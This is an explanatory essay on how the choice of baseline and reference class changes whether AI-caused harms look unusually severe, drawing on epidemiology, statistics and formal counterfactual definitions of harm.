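# Choosing the baseline when judging whether AI-caused harms are unusually severe

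## What a claim of unusually severe harm compares

To claim that an AI system does unusual harm is to compare it with a baseline, even if the baseline is unstated. The baseline may be a human professional, no service at all, an earlier piece of software, or a standard for how the system should behave. Arguments about chatbots, driverless cars and the most capable AI models often depend on which baseline is chosen. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness and injury in populations, have dealt with the same choice for much longer, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from their field.

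"Chatbots are bad for mental health" is a typical claim of this kind. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) opens with a version of it, summarizing that chatbots pose significant risks to mental health and often worsen suicide, self-harm and delusions ("iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by treatment). The bare claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the outcome, the exposure denominator, the population and the baseline.

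The choice of outcome matters because "mental health" covers loneliness, depression, delusions and suicide, and one can improve while another gets worse. A person who talks to a chatbot every night might feel less lonely but also hold a false belief more firmly. Someone who measures only loneliness would see the benefit and miss the harm.

The exposure denominator is the measure of use in a rate of harm, such as the number of users, messages, hours or miles. Suppose two chatbots each have five cases of some harm per million users in a year, but users of the first send 100 messages a week and users of the second send ten. The two are equally harmful per user, but the second is ten times as harmful per message. Epidemiologists often count in person-years, where one unit is one person observed for one year. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in the epidemiology textbook of the US Centers for Disease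 Control and Prevention, warns that this unit treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten, which is wrong when risk grows with time. A rate per hour of chatbot use makes the same assumption. If the harm comes mainly from very long conversations, ten people who talk for an hour each are not equivalent to one person who talks for ten hours, and the hourly rate will hide the difference.

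Changing the population can reverse a ranking. In 2002, leukemia killed more people in the United States than HIV did, 21,498 compared with 14,095. Among people under 65, however, HIV killed more, 13,582 compared with 6,221. The CDC notes that an advocate for leukemia research might use the figures for all ages, while an advocate for HIV research might use those for people under 65. Claims about "chatbot users" involve a similar choice, because the term could mean all adults, teenagers, or people who already have a psychotic illness.

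In the 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on the baseline, meaning what the person would otherwise have done. A different baseline can change both the size of the effect and whether it is a benefit or a harm. A chatbot companion may do a lonely person good compared with an evening alone, but no good, or even harm, compared with an evening among friends.

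Researchers who study exposures such as noise and air pollution use nearly the same checklist, called PECO, for population, exposure, comparator and outcome. In *Identifying the PECO*, Morgan, Whaley and colleagues concentrate on the exposure and the comparator because they consider the other two easier to define. In their examples about hearing loss, a researcher can compare pregnancies exposed to the most noise with those exposed to the least, airline pilots with people in quiet jobs, or today's street noise with noise 20 decibels lower. Each comparison answers a different question about noise and hearing.

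*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, gives an example of a fully specified drug question: in adults with type 2 diabetes, do SGLT2 inhibitors lower the risk of a hospital stay for heart failure compared with DPP-4 inhibitors, another class of diabetes drug? Specifying the chatbot claim in the same way would produce a question that has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet. It might ask whether adults with moderate depression who talk to a general-purpose chatbot every week make more suicide attempts per 100,000 person-years than they would have made while waiting for a therapist.

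It is not obvious how precisely a claim must specify what it compares. Lecture slides from Princeton University use the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's example, "Does drinking fresh water kill?", and narrow it first to a swig of fresh water and then to a swig from the Broad Street pump, the source of a cholera outbreak in London in 1854. Hernán advises continuing "until no meaningful vagueness remains." *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* contains an objection to following this advice strictly. People can reach a given weight through exercise or liposuction, perhaps with different effects on how long they live, so a strict follower of Hernán could not even call obesity a cause of death. The objection has force for states such as obesity but less for chatbots, which a person can choose not to use and a company can alter or withdraw. A workable test for claims about chatbots is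 whether two readers would count the same things.

### Three meanings of "unusually severe"

An AI system may be worse per event, meaning that when something goes wrong, the harm is greater than it would have been under the baseline. Epidemiologists measure this for diseases with the death-to-case ratio, the number of deaths from a disease divided by the number of new cases in the same period. The ratio is close to 1 for rabies and close to 0 for the common cold. In clinical trials, "severe" also describes individual events. It refers to intensity, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, and a high fever can count as severe even if the patient doesn't need to go to hospital.

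The harm may also be more frequent, with each event no worse than usual. Diphtheria shows that frequency and severity per event can move in opposite directions. In the 1950s the United States had 23,750 cases and 1,710 deaths, about 7 deaths per 100 cases. In the 1990s it had 22 cases and 5 deaths, about 23 per 100. The disease had almost disappeared, but each case was about three times as deadly, though the later rate is based on very few cases.

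Finally, the total harm may be larger because the system is so widely used. Total harm is the rate of harm multiplied by the amount of use, so it can grow even as a system becomes safer. Suppose human drivers in a city crash once per million miles and drive 100 million miles a year, which makes 100 crashes. Driverless cars then replace them and crash half as often, but rides become so cheap that the cars cover 300 million miles a year and crash 150 times. Someone who calls the cars unusually dangerous is wrong about crashes per mile but right about total crashes, and hasn't yet addressed whether each crash is worse. The manufacturer will want to quote crashes per mile, but a hospital planning its emergency beds needs the total.

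### Rates, ratios and differences

A rate is the number of events divided by the exposure denominator, over a stated period. Rates describe groups. Rothman (2002), in an epidemiology textbook, calls it usually pointless to measure risk in a single person, who either gets the disease or does not. Two simple calculations then compare the rate among users of an AI system with the rate under the baseline:

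- rate ratio = rate with the AI system ÷ rate under the baseline
- risk difference = rate with the AI system − rate under the baseline

Suppose some harm happens to one person per million each year under the baseline, and to two per million among users of a chatbot. The rate ratio is 2 ÷ 1 = 2, and the risk difference is 2 − 1 = 1 per million. With a billion users, that difference comes to 1,000 extra cases a year. The total among users is 2,000, half of which would have happened anyway. A newspaper that collected all 2,000 stories would usually have no way to tell which cases were the extra ones.

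A rise from one to two cases per million can be described as doubling the risk or as adding one case per million, and the first sounds much worse. With a common harm, the difference can sound worse than the ratio. A rise from 1,000 to 1,100 cases per million is a ratio of only 1.1, but it adds 100 cases per million, or 100,000 among a billion users. Epidemiologists tend to use ratios when they ask whether something causes a disease, and differences when they ask how much it matters for public health. A claim about AI harm needs both the ratio and the difference, along with the number of users.

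The subtraction also assumes that the two groups would have had the same rate of harm without the exposure. In a CDC textbook example, lung cancer kills 0.57 per 1,000 light smokers a year and 0.07 per 1,000 nonsmokers. The ratio is about 8 and the difference is 0.5 per 1,000, so about 88% of the smokers' lung cancer deaths might be due to smoking if, as the textbook specifies, the groups are comparable in all other ways. People who open a chatbot at three in the morning may differ from people who are asleep, so the figure of 1,000 extra cases holds only if the chatbot users would have suffered the harm at the baseline's rate without the chatbot.

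### Four families of baseline

Using a human professional as the baseline means comparing how people fare with the machine and with the trained person it might replace. A clinic choosing between a chatbot and another therapist needs this comparison, as does a regulator deciding whether a car may drive itself. The comparison assumes that the professional is available. Whoever uses it must also decide whom to count, such as all drivers or only sober ones. This means choosing a reference class, the group of similar cases used to judge a single case.

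Many people have no professional or friend to turn to. Nautilus' *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* includes Bloom's remark that "for most people real human attention is scarce." For people with neither, the natural baseline is no service, and the system is harmful if it leaves them worse off than that. The baseline still has to specify what they would do without a chatbot, because sleep is a different alternative from hours of online video.

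People can also refuse to accept the baseline. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes colleagues who favor AI in the clinic because "there are no people for these jobs." The contributor replies that the money going into generative AI could pay to train many mental health professionals and rebuild community spaces. More data on chatbots would not settle this disagreement, because the colleagues are comparing chatbots with the present shortage and the contributor is comparing them with what the same money might have bought.

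Earlier software is the baseline for judging whether a new system has changed anything. It might be a search engine, a scripted chatbot, or last year's version of the same model. A developer needs this comparison before releasing an update. A favorable result can mean little, since a system that improves on a bad predecessor may still be bad.

An ideal standard describes how a system ought to behave, whether or not any person or program has ever behaved that way. It is used to judge whether a system is good enough, and a system can fail even when every available alternative is worse. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test along these lines. Clinicians, educators and researchers propose behaviors to look for, the team marks each one as beneficial or harmful, and a language model then scores chatbots on them in simulated conversations.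 A bad score shows that a chatbot departed from the experts' criteria, but not that any user ended up worse off.

Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists the kinds of control group for a drug trial: patients on a placebo, on no treatment, on a different dose or on another active drug, and patients from outside the trial, such as historical cases. These groups all consist of real people with actual outcomes, so none corresponds to the ideal standard, which has no patients. This difference affects the arithmetic. The table below compares the chatbot from the earlier example, with two harms per million users a year, with invented rates for each family.

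| Baseline | Harms per million a year under the baseline | Rate ratio | Risk difference per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 1 | 2 | 1 more |
| Nothing | 4 | 0.5 | 2 fewer |
| Earlier software | 2 | 1 | none |
| Ideal standard of no harm | 0 | undefined | 2 more |

The ratio in the last row would require dividing by zero, so only the difference is meaningful when the baseline is no harm. All the rows describe the same chatbot. Depending on the baseline, a writer could honestly report that it doubles the risk, halves it, leaves it unchanged or falls short of a standard of no harm.

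None of the baselines is correct for every question. Tappin gives the example that the same drug may do well against a placebo but look useless, or even harmful, against the existing treatment. Morgan and colleagues hold that no way of framing the comparison is superior to another, since each suits a different stage of research or a different decision. But the question being asked does narrow the choice. For the effect of chatbots on individuals and society, Tappin thinks the correct baseline is whatever people would have been doing otherwise. This is close to the counterfactual definition of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a decision as harmful to a person if and only if "she would have been better off" without it.

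Without the chatbot, its users would usually have done a mixture of things. Suppose one in ten would have seen a professional and the other nine would have had no help. Using the rates in the table, the baseline is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7 harms per million, well above the chatbot's 2 per million. But if the chatbot's rate is the same in both groups, it still doubles the risk for those who would have seen a professional.

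## Choosing the group a case is judged against

After choosing a baseline, an evaluator still has to choose which group's rate to use for it. If the baseline for a chatbot is no service, the rate could come from all adults without a therapist, or only from those who are depressed and under 25. These groups have different rates of harm, so the choice can affect whether the chatbot looks dangerous or safe. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever someone uses a frequency to judge a case, including background rates of suicide and psychosis, and crash rates for a country or a single city.

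The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Venn wrote that everything has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. One of Venn's examples is the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and people with tuberculosis reach that age at different rates, and Smith belongs to both groups.

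In 1949 Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled." Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, applies this rule to a neighbor's dachshund called Flint. Someone who knows how often dogs and dachshunds have fleas should use the figure for dachshunds to judge how likely Flint is to have them.

The rule's two requirements conflict. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members, so its rate is less certain. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of a life insurer estimating how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and each way of choosing them can produce a different death rate.

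### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose an AI product has 40 harms per 100,000 users in a year. Among a million adults who do not use it, 100 suffer the same harm. That million includes 5,000 people who resemble the product's users in age and psychiatric history, and 3 of them suffer it.

| Reference class | Events | People | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Rate ratio for the product | Risk difference per 100,000 |
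|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: all non-users | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 8 to 12 | 4 | 30 more |
| Narrow: similar non-users | 3 | 5,000 | 60 | 12 to 175 | 0.67 | 20 fewer |

The product looks four times as harmful as the broad class and a third less harmful than the narrow one. With a million users, that means 300 more harms a year than at the broad class's rate, or 200 fewer than at the narrow class's rate.

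The narrow class is better matched, but its rate is less certain. It has only three events, so the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 175 per 100,000. At 12, the product would be more than three times as harmful as the baseline, and at 175 it would be less than a quarter as harmful. To include 100 events, as the broad class does, the narrow class would need about 167,000 people instead of 5,000.

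Reichenbach's rule can't be applied here until someone decides whether 3 events in 5,000 people count as reliable statistics. Thorn describes a more exact test from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which each rate is a range. The narrow class is used unless the broad class's range lies entirely inside the narrow class's range, because then the narrow class only makes the estimate vaguer.

With 95% intervals as the ranges, the broad class runs from 8.1 to 12.2 per 100,000 and the narrow class from 12.4 to 175. The broad range falls just outside the narrow one, so Kyburg's test selects the narrow class. The product's 40 per 100,000 is within the narrow range, so nobody can say whether it is better or worse than the baseline. If one fewer of the 5,000 people had come to harm, leaving two, the narrow range would be about 5 to 145. The broad range would then fit inside it, the test would select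 the broad class, and the product would look about four times worse than the baseline. One fewer case would therefore lead to a more confident conclusion. Thorn separately objects that Kyburg's test sometimes allows an inference from the broad class when it should not.

Neither rule helps when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In another of Thorn's examples, 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, Flint is both, and nobody has figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach would make no judgment until someone collected them. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between 40% and 60%. Applying this reasoning to harms is risky because risk factors can compound. If one in a thousand chatbot users under 25 has a crisis, and so does one in a thousand users with bipolar disorder, the rate among young users with bipolar disorder could be higher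 than one in a thousand.

A class can also be narrow for a bad reason. Thorn describes a class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and it makes Flint's early death look almost certain, but only because someone chose its members by their outcome. A group of chatbot users drawn from news reports of suicides has the same defect.

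### Whether another theory of probability avoids the problem

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main rivals to the theory that probabilities are frequencies also face versions of the problem. One rival divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, so its answer depends on how someone divides them. Another treats probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, which depends on how someone describes the set-up. A third treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, this theory avoids the problem but gives no guidance about what to believe. If beliefs must match observed frequencies, the person has to choose which frequencies. Hájek concludes that the theories that escape the problem do so by being uninformative.

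The logical theory of probability, which holds that evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree, also faces the problem of choosing a group to judge a case against. Franklin defends the theory in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, but still has to ask how likely a swan in a zoo is to be black if 15% of swans and 60% of the zoo's animals are black.

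Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities given some stated condition, as the basic kind. In the invented example, the probability of harm is 10 per 100,000 given membership of the broad class and 60 per 100,000 given membership of the narrow one. Both statements can be true, and there is no further fact about which number is the real probability. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but a regulator still has to choose which number to act on.

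### Choosing a class as choosing a model

Lawyers often face this practical problem. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. According to a legal treatise that Cheng cites, most courts let such a claim reach a jury if studies show that exposure at least doubles the risk. The woman wants a low background risk, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The company points out that she smokes, which raises her background risk. In a lawsuit over the invented AI product, the claimant would cite the broad class, where the ratio is 4, and the company would cite the narrow class, where it is below 1.

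Cheng proposes treating the choice of a class as the choice of a statistical model. To predict students' grades from their hours of study, a statistician could draw a straight line through the data or a curve with several bends. The curve passes closer to the points, but partly because it follows random noise, so it may predict new students' grades less well. Cheng argues that an overly narrow class fits noise in the same way, while an overly broad one ignores real differences. Fit alone cannot settle the choice because, as *Model Selection* notes, one can always find a model that fits the data better.

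Statisticians therefore use criteria that penalize complexity. The best known comes from Hirotugu Akaike:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. Each extra quantity adds 2 to the score, so it is worth including only if it raises 2 ln L by more than 2.

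In the example, a model with one rate for the whole million people has k = 1, and a model that gives the 5,000 similar people their own rate has k = 2. The second model improves the fit by about 5.8 for an added penalty of 2, so the criterion favors a separate class. If only one of the 5,000 had been harmed, the improvement would be 0.4 and a single class would score better. With two people harmed, the improvement is 2.6, still enough for a separate class, although Kyburg's test selects the broad class on the same data.

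The penalty grows quickly as features are added. Five yes-or-no features, such as being under 25 or having a previous diagnosis, divide people into 32 groups. Giving each group its own rate adds 31 quantities and raises the penalty by 62. Each group would also have only about three of the 100 events on average.

Akaike's criterion can justify using the narrow class for AI harms, but the narrow rate remains just as uncertain, with an interval of 12 to 175. Akaike also derived the criterion for large samples, so three events are a weak basis for applying it.

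Cheng limits the proposal to the courtroom. Nobody knows how to find the single best model for a given phenomenon, but a court only has to decide which side's reference class is better. A regulator who receives only one class from the company that makes the product has no other class to compare it with.

Choosing the comparison group after seeing the cases creates another difficulty. According to *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, criteria such as Akaike's cannot correct for overfitting when people design their models after seeing the data or try too many of them. People often choose the comparison group for AI harms after the cases become public. A critic who tries twenty comparison groups and reports the one with the lowest background rate can't correct the result with Akaike's formula.

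### Which features matter

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied that Cheng's method is workable but that there is a simpler one. The first step is to identify the relevant features, meaning those that carry some information about the outcome. For example, the number of bathrooms is relevant to the price of a house, but the street number usually isn't. The right class then consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. This also corrects Reichenbach's rule, since narrowing a class by an irrelevant feature, such as the brand of phone a chatbot user has, doesn't make it a better class.

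Franklin's main example is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who smuggled heroin through New York's Kennedy Airport. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, and it used the average for Nigerian smugglers caught there during the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on a bridge, but nobody thought toll collectors were a sensible group for estimating how much heroin he had carried.

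The judgment about toll collectors came from prior knowledge, which Franklin accepts, along with correlations in the data, as evidence that a feature is relevant. For AI harms, prior knowledge will often be the better source. We can't tell from three events which of a dozen features matter, but psychiatrists knew long before chatbots existed that a previous suicide attempt raises the risk of another. They have no comparable history for features of the product itself, such as whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

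Even with a correct list of features, the class may be too small to give a reliable rate. If five relevant features each apply independently to one person in five, only 320 people in a million have all five. At 60 harms per 100,000 people a year, those 320 would suffer an average of 0.2 harms a year. The analyst must then use broader classes that share only some of the features, and the rates for these classes may conflict. Franklin gives the example of Jones, a Texan philosopher in an imaginary world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Franklin calls the problem of combining the two figures "unsolved."

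An analyst could average the two classes' rates. Franklin describes smoothing methods, which replace each data point with a weighted average of those nearby, and a similar method would pull the narrow class's rate toward the broad one. Suppose the analyst gives the broad class the weight of 5,000 additional people. At the broad class's rate, they would contribute half an event, so the blended rate is 3.5 events in 10,000 people, or 35 per 100,000, and the product looks slightly worse than the baseline. With a weight of 20,000 people, the blended rate is 5 in 25,000, or 20 per 100,000, and the product looks twice as harmful as the baseline. Statisticians often choose such weights by checking which ones best predict data that they have left out, but with three events there is almost no data to leave out.

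### Many predictions and single cases

Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no purely statistical solution for one person, but they prove that it shrinks as data accumulate when a model makes predictions about thousands of people.

Their argument concerns two models that look equally good but often disagree, such as two that a hospital uses to predict which patients will be readmitted. The hospital takes the patients for whom the predictions differ substantially and splits them into two groups according to which model's prediction is higher. Suppose that in the larger group the first model predicts 30% readmissions on average and the second 10%. Whatever the true figure, at least one model must be wrong by ten percentage points or more. If 28% were readmitted, the second model was wrong about this group, and the hospital can raise that model's predictions for it.

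Each correction reduces a model's overall error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the two models make similar predictions for nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 records would be enough, with 95% confidence, to bring two reasonably accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people.

That is useful for hospital readmissions, which are common, but much less useful for rare harms. Rates of 10 and 60 per 100,000 are 0.01% and 0.06%, so by a standard of five percentage points the two classes already count as agreeing, even though one rate is six times the other. The guarantee also allows disagreement about 5% of people, so it could hold even if the classes disagreed about all 5,000 similar people, who are only 0.5% of the million.

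Tightening the standard until 10 and 60 per 100,000 count as different would require roughly 21 billion records under Roth and Tolbert's formula, more than the number of people alive. That figure already allows for the smaller errors that come with rare outcomes. It is so large because the number of records grows as the margin shrinks, by a power of 3.5, and because the guarantee covers any two models. Comparing two groups named in advance takes far fewer people, judging by the figure of 167,000 for the narrow class.

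The proof also assumes that all the records come from the same unchanging population, but AI products can change within months. At 40 harms per 100,000 users a year, it takes 250,000 person-years of use to observe 100 events. If a version of the product lasts three months, a million people have to use it for all three months. An analyst can pool several versions to get more events, but some of those versions will differ from the current product. This is the same trade-off between similarity and sample size that arises when grouping people. Rates among non-users are less affected, since an update doesn't directly affect people who never use the product.

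### Predicting a case and estimating an effect

Much of this literature is about prediction, but a claim that an AI system does harm is usually about an effect, which needs a different reference class. To predict whether a current user of the invented product will come to harm, the obvious class is other users, whose rate is 40 per 100,000. The figures of 10 and 60 come from people who do not use the product, and they matter only for estimating what the users' rate would have been without it.

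Any informative feature helps with prediction, whether or not it causes the outcome. Franklin notes that a relevant feature may be a cause or only a symptom. Searching for a crisis line's number may predict a suicide attempt well, but blocking the search would not prevent the attempt.

Even a perfect reference class does not show causation. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set the highest standard for a class, which is that dividing it further would not change the rate. Suppose that users of a chatbot form such a class, with 40 harms per 100,000, and that non-users of the same age and medical history form another, with 20. Both rates give ideal predictions. But if people start using the chatbot in the week a personal crisis begins, and none of the non-users is in crisis, the crisis could account for the whole difference. In that case, taking the chatbot away would not prevent any of the harms.

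Adding features can even make an estimate of the effect worse. Loneliness may help predict which users will come to harm. But if the chatbot makes people lonelier, comparing users with equally lonely non-users hides the harm it causes through loneliness. The narrow class in the example would have this flaw if its members resembled users after months with the product rather than before they started.

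## Defining harm by what would have happened otherwise

To estimate an AI system's effect, an evaluator has to know how its users would have fared without it. Under the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms people who would have been better off without it and benefits those who would have been worse off.

The definition does not specify what would have happened instead. Computer scientists have written formal versions of it in which the baseline must be an explicit term.

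### A default action as the baseline

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action against a default action. When the possible outcomes can be listed, their formula is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the action taken, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, such as a patient's age and medical history.
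- y is the outcome that occurred.
- Y_ā is the outcome the same person would have had under the default action, and y* is one of its possible values. The sum runs over all of them.
- P is the probability of that value, given what happened.
- M is a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and circumstances produce outcomes.
- U is how good an action and its outcome are for the person.
- max{0, …} replaces negative values with zero, so cases where the default would have been worse do not cancel out harm.

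The baseline is ā. Swapping the two U terms gives the formula for benefit.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients recover. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would have died, 40% compared with 30%, so both raise the recovery rate by 30 percentage points.

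Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected utility minus the default's equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it can subtract an extra penalty of λ times the expected harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Changing the default action ā can change whether an action counts as harmful, even when the action and its outcome stay the same. Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives no treatment, and the patient dies. The natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor harmed the patient in expectation. If a bystander with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is no treatment, so the formula gives zero harm.

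### A default level of well-being as the baseline

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. An action x harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d
- H2: for some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

Here o is the actual outcome, o′ is a different possible outcome, u gives the utility of each to the person, and d is the default utility. The same three authors turned this into an amount in *Quantifying Harm* (2022):

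harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest harm counts. The baseline, d, limits how much harm an action can do.

In one example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. If Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because the baseline is the $5 she could have left, not the full $20. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the harm is zero, even though the waiter would have preferred $30.

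On this account, the two treatments cause different amounts of harm. Beckers and colleagues set d at the utility of being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, while treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those. Beckers and colleagues object to Richens and colleagues' assumption that the default is not to treat, because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

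Richens and colleagues reply that doctors usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo. A drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, but people don't normally call it harmful. This seems right for a warning label, which patients read to learn what the drug itself may do to them. A clinic choosing between the two drugs also needs to know which patients would do worse if it picked the wrong one. Similarly, a chatbot could leave every user better off than no service would and still count as harming some of them if the baseline d is the result a good counsellor would achieve.

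### Why averages do not settle individual harm

A trial that counted only recoveries and deaths could not tell the two treatments apart, because both raise recovery from 50% to 80%. The same problem arises when an AI system performs better on average than a human professional. Suppose an AI helps 60 people in 100 and a counsellor would have helped 50. If k is the number whom both would help, the other numbers follow:

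| | Counsellor would help | Counsellor would not help |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps | k | 60 − k |
| AI does not help | 50 − k | k − 10 |

No cell can be negative, so k must be between 10 and 50. The AI therefore fails 50 − k people whom the counsellor would have helped (0 to 40 people) and helps 60 − k people whom the counsellor would have failed (10 to 50 people). The second number is always 10 more than the first, and we can learn only this difference from the averages.

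In general, if the AI helps a share *a* of people and the counsellor would help a share *c*, the share harmed relative to the counsellor has these limits, known as Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(0, c − a) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(c, 1 − a)

The upper limit cannot exceed *c* because the AI can do worse than the counsellor only where the counsellor would have succeeded. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies this reasoning to software that advises human experts. If the baseline is the expert working alone, the software can do harm only in cases the expert would have got right.

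A larger trial would not narrow the range of 0 to 40, because no one can observe the same person both with the AI and with the counsellor. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the share of all people whom the AI would fail but the counsellor would have helped would be 50% × 40% = 20%. The share is lower if people who respond to one also tend to respond to the other. Statisticians often assume such a link for medical treatments, because healthier patients tend to do better on any of them. The assumption is less safe for counselling, where some people may open up only to a machine and others only to a person.

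Information about the users can narrow the range. Suppose 50 of the 100 people have mild problems, and the AI and the counsellor would each help 45 of them. Of the 50 with severe problems, the AI would help 15 and the counsellor 5. The totals are still 60 and 50, but in each group there are now at most 5 people whom the AI would fail to help and the counsellor would have helped, so the range narrows to 0 to 10.

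Whether the range matters depends on how much worse it is to harm someone than to fail to help them. If the AI harms h people relative to the counsellor, it benefits h + 10. Suppose each harm counts w times as much as a benefit. At w = 2, the AI is preferable only if h is no more than 10, so we can't choose between them from the averages alone. If w is 1.25 or less, the AI is preferable anywhere in the range from 0 to 40.

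Some statisticians think harms should not get extra weight. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection by Gelman and Mikhaeil based on Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, 1/7 of all players (about 14%) would die with the first gun but survive the second, and 5/42 (about 12%) would survive the first but die with the second. A rule that counts a death caused twice as much as a death prevented therefore selects the more dangerous gun.

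Koch and colleagues respond with the example of a judge who can release people awaiting trial or impose cash bail. With the same numbers, bail prevents 14% of defendants from being rearrested but causes another 12% to be rearrested. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state causes than to the harm it prevents. The two examples suggest that this extra weight needs a reason specific to the decision, such as a duty not to coerce people.

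### Harm that would have happened anyway

In an example from the philosopher Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The simple counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which most people find absurd. Philosophers call this problem pre-emption.

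Beckers and colleagues solve this problem with a more elaborate definition of causation. When they ask what would have happened without the heart attack, they hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman. In that scenario he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues solve it by counting only some of the causal paths from an act to its outcome. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve and conclude that Alice harmed Bob.

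Each side objects to the other's solution. Beckers and colleagues say that choosing the paths freely lets people tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who does not rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. If the analysis holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction caused the death and counts as harm, even though a rescue attempt would not have saved the soldier.

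Pre-emption matters for responsibility but much less for rates. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's dangerous diet advice and falls ill, but would have found the same advice on a web forum an hour later. A court may reasonably hold the chatbot's maker responsible, but an epidemiologist estimating how many extra illnesses the chatbot causes should leave this one out, since it would have happened anyway.

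People can also disagree about which alternatives to consider. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, while its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing, Bob would have been hurt more severely, and the manufacturer can argue that the car's action was justified. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right about his driving and alerting him counts as an option, the car left him worse off than an alert would have.

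### Harm and failing to benefit

Another objection is that the simple account treats every missed favor as a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the simple account, Batman harmed him.

Both formal accounts avoid this by choosing a baseline in which Robin gets nothing. Beckers and colleagues add that if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season, he can expect them again and is harmed if none arrive. They make the same point about waiters, who can expect a tip in the United States but not in much of Europe. In each pair of cases, the physical facts and the person's preferences are the same, and only the expectation differs.

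The same applies when a user tells a chatbot about chest pain and the chatbot fails to suggest seeing a doctor. This omission harms the user if the company sells the chatbot as a medical adviser, because users can then expect that advice. If users are owed nothing, the chatbot has only failed to help. The formulas show exactly where the two sides disagree, but neither determines what a user is owed. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, whereas Bradley concluded that the idea of harm is a jumble and should be replaced.

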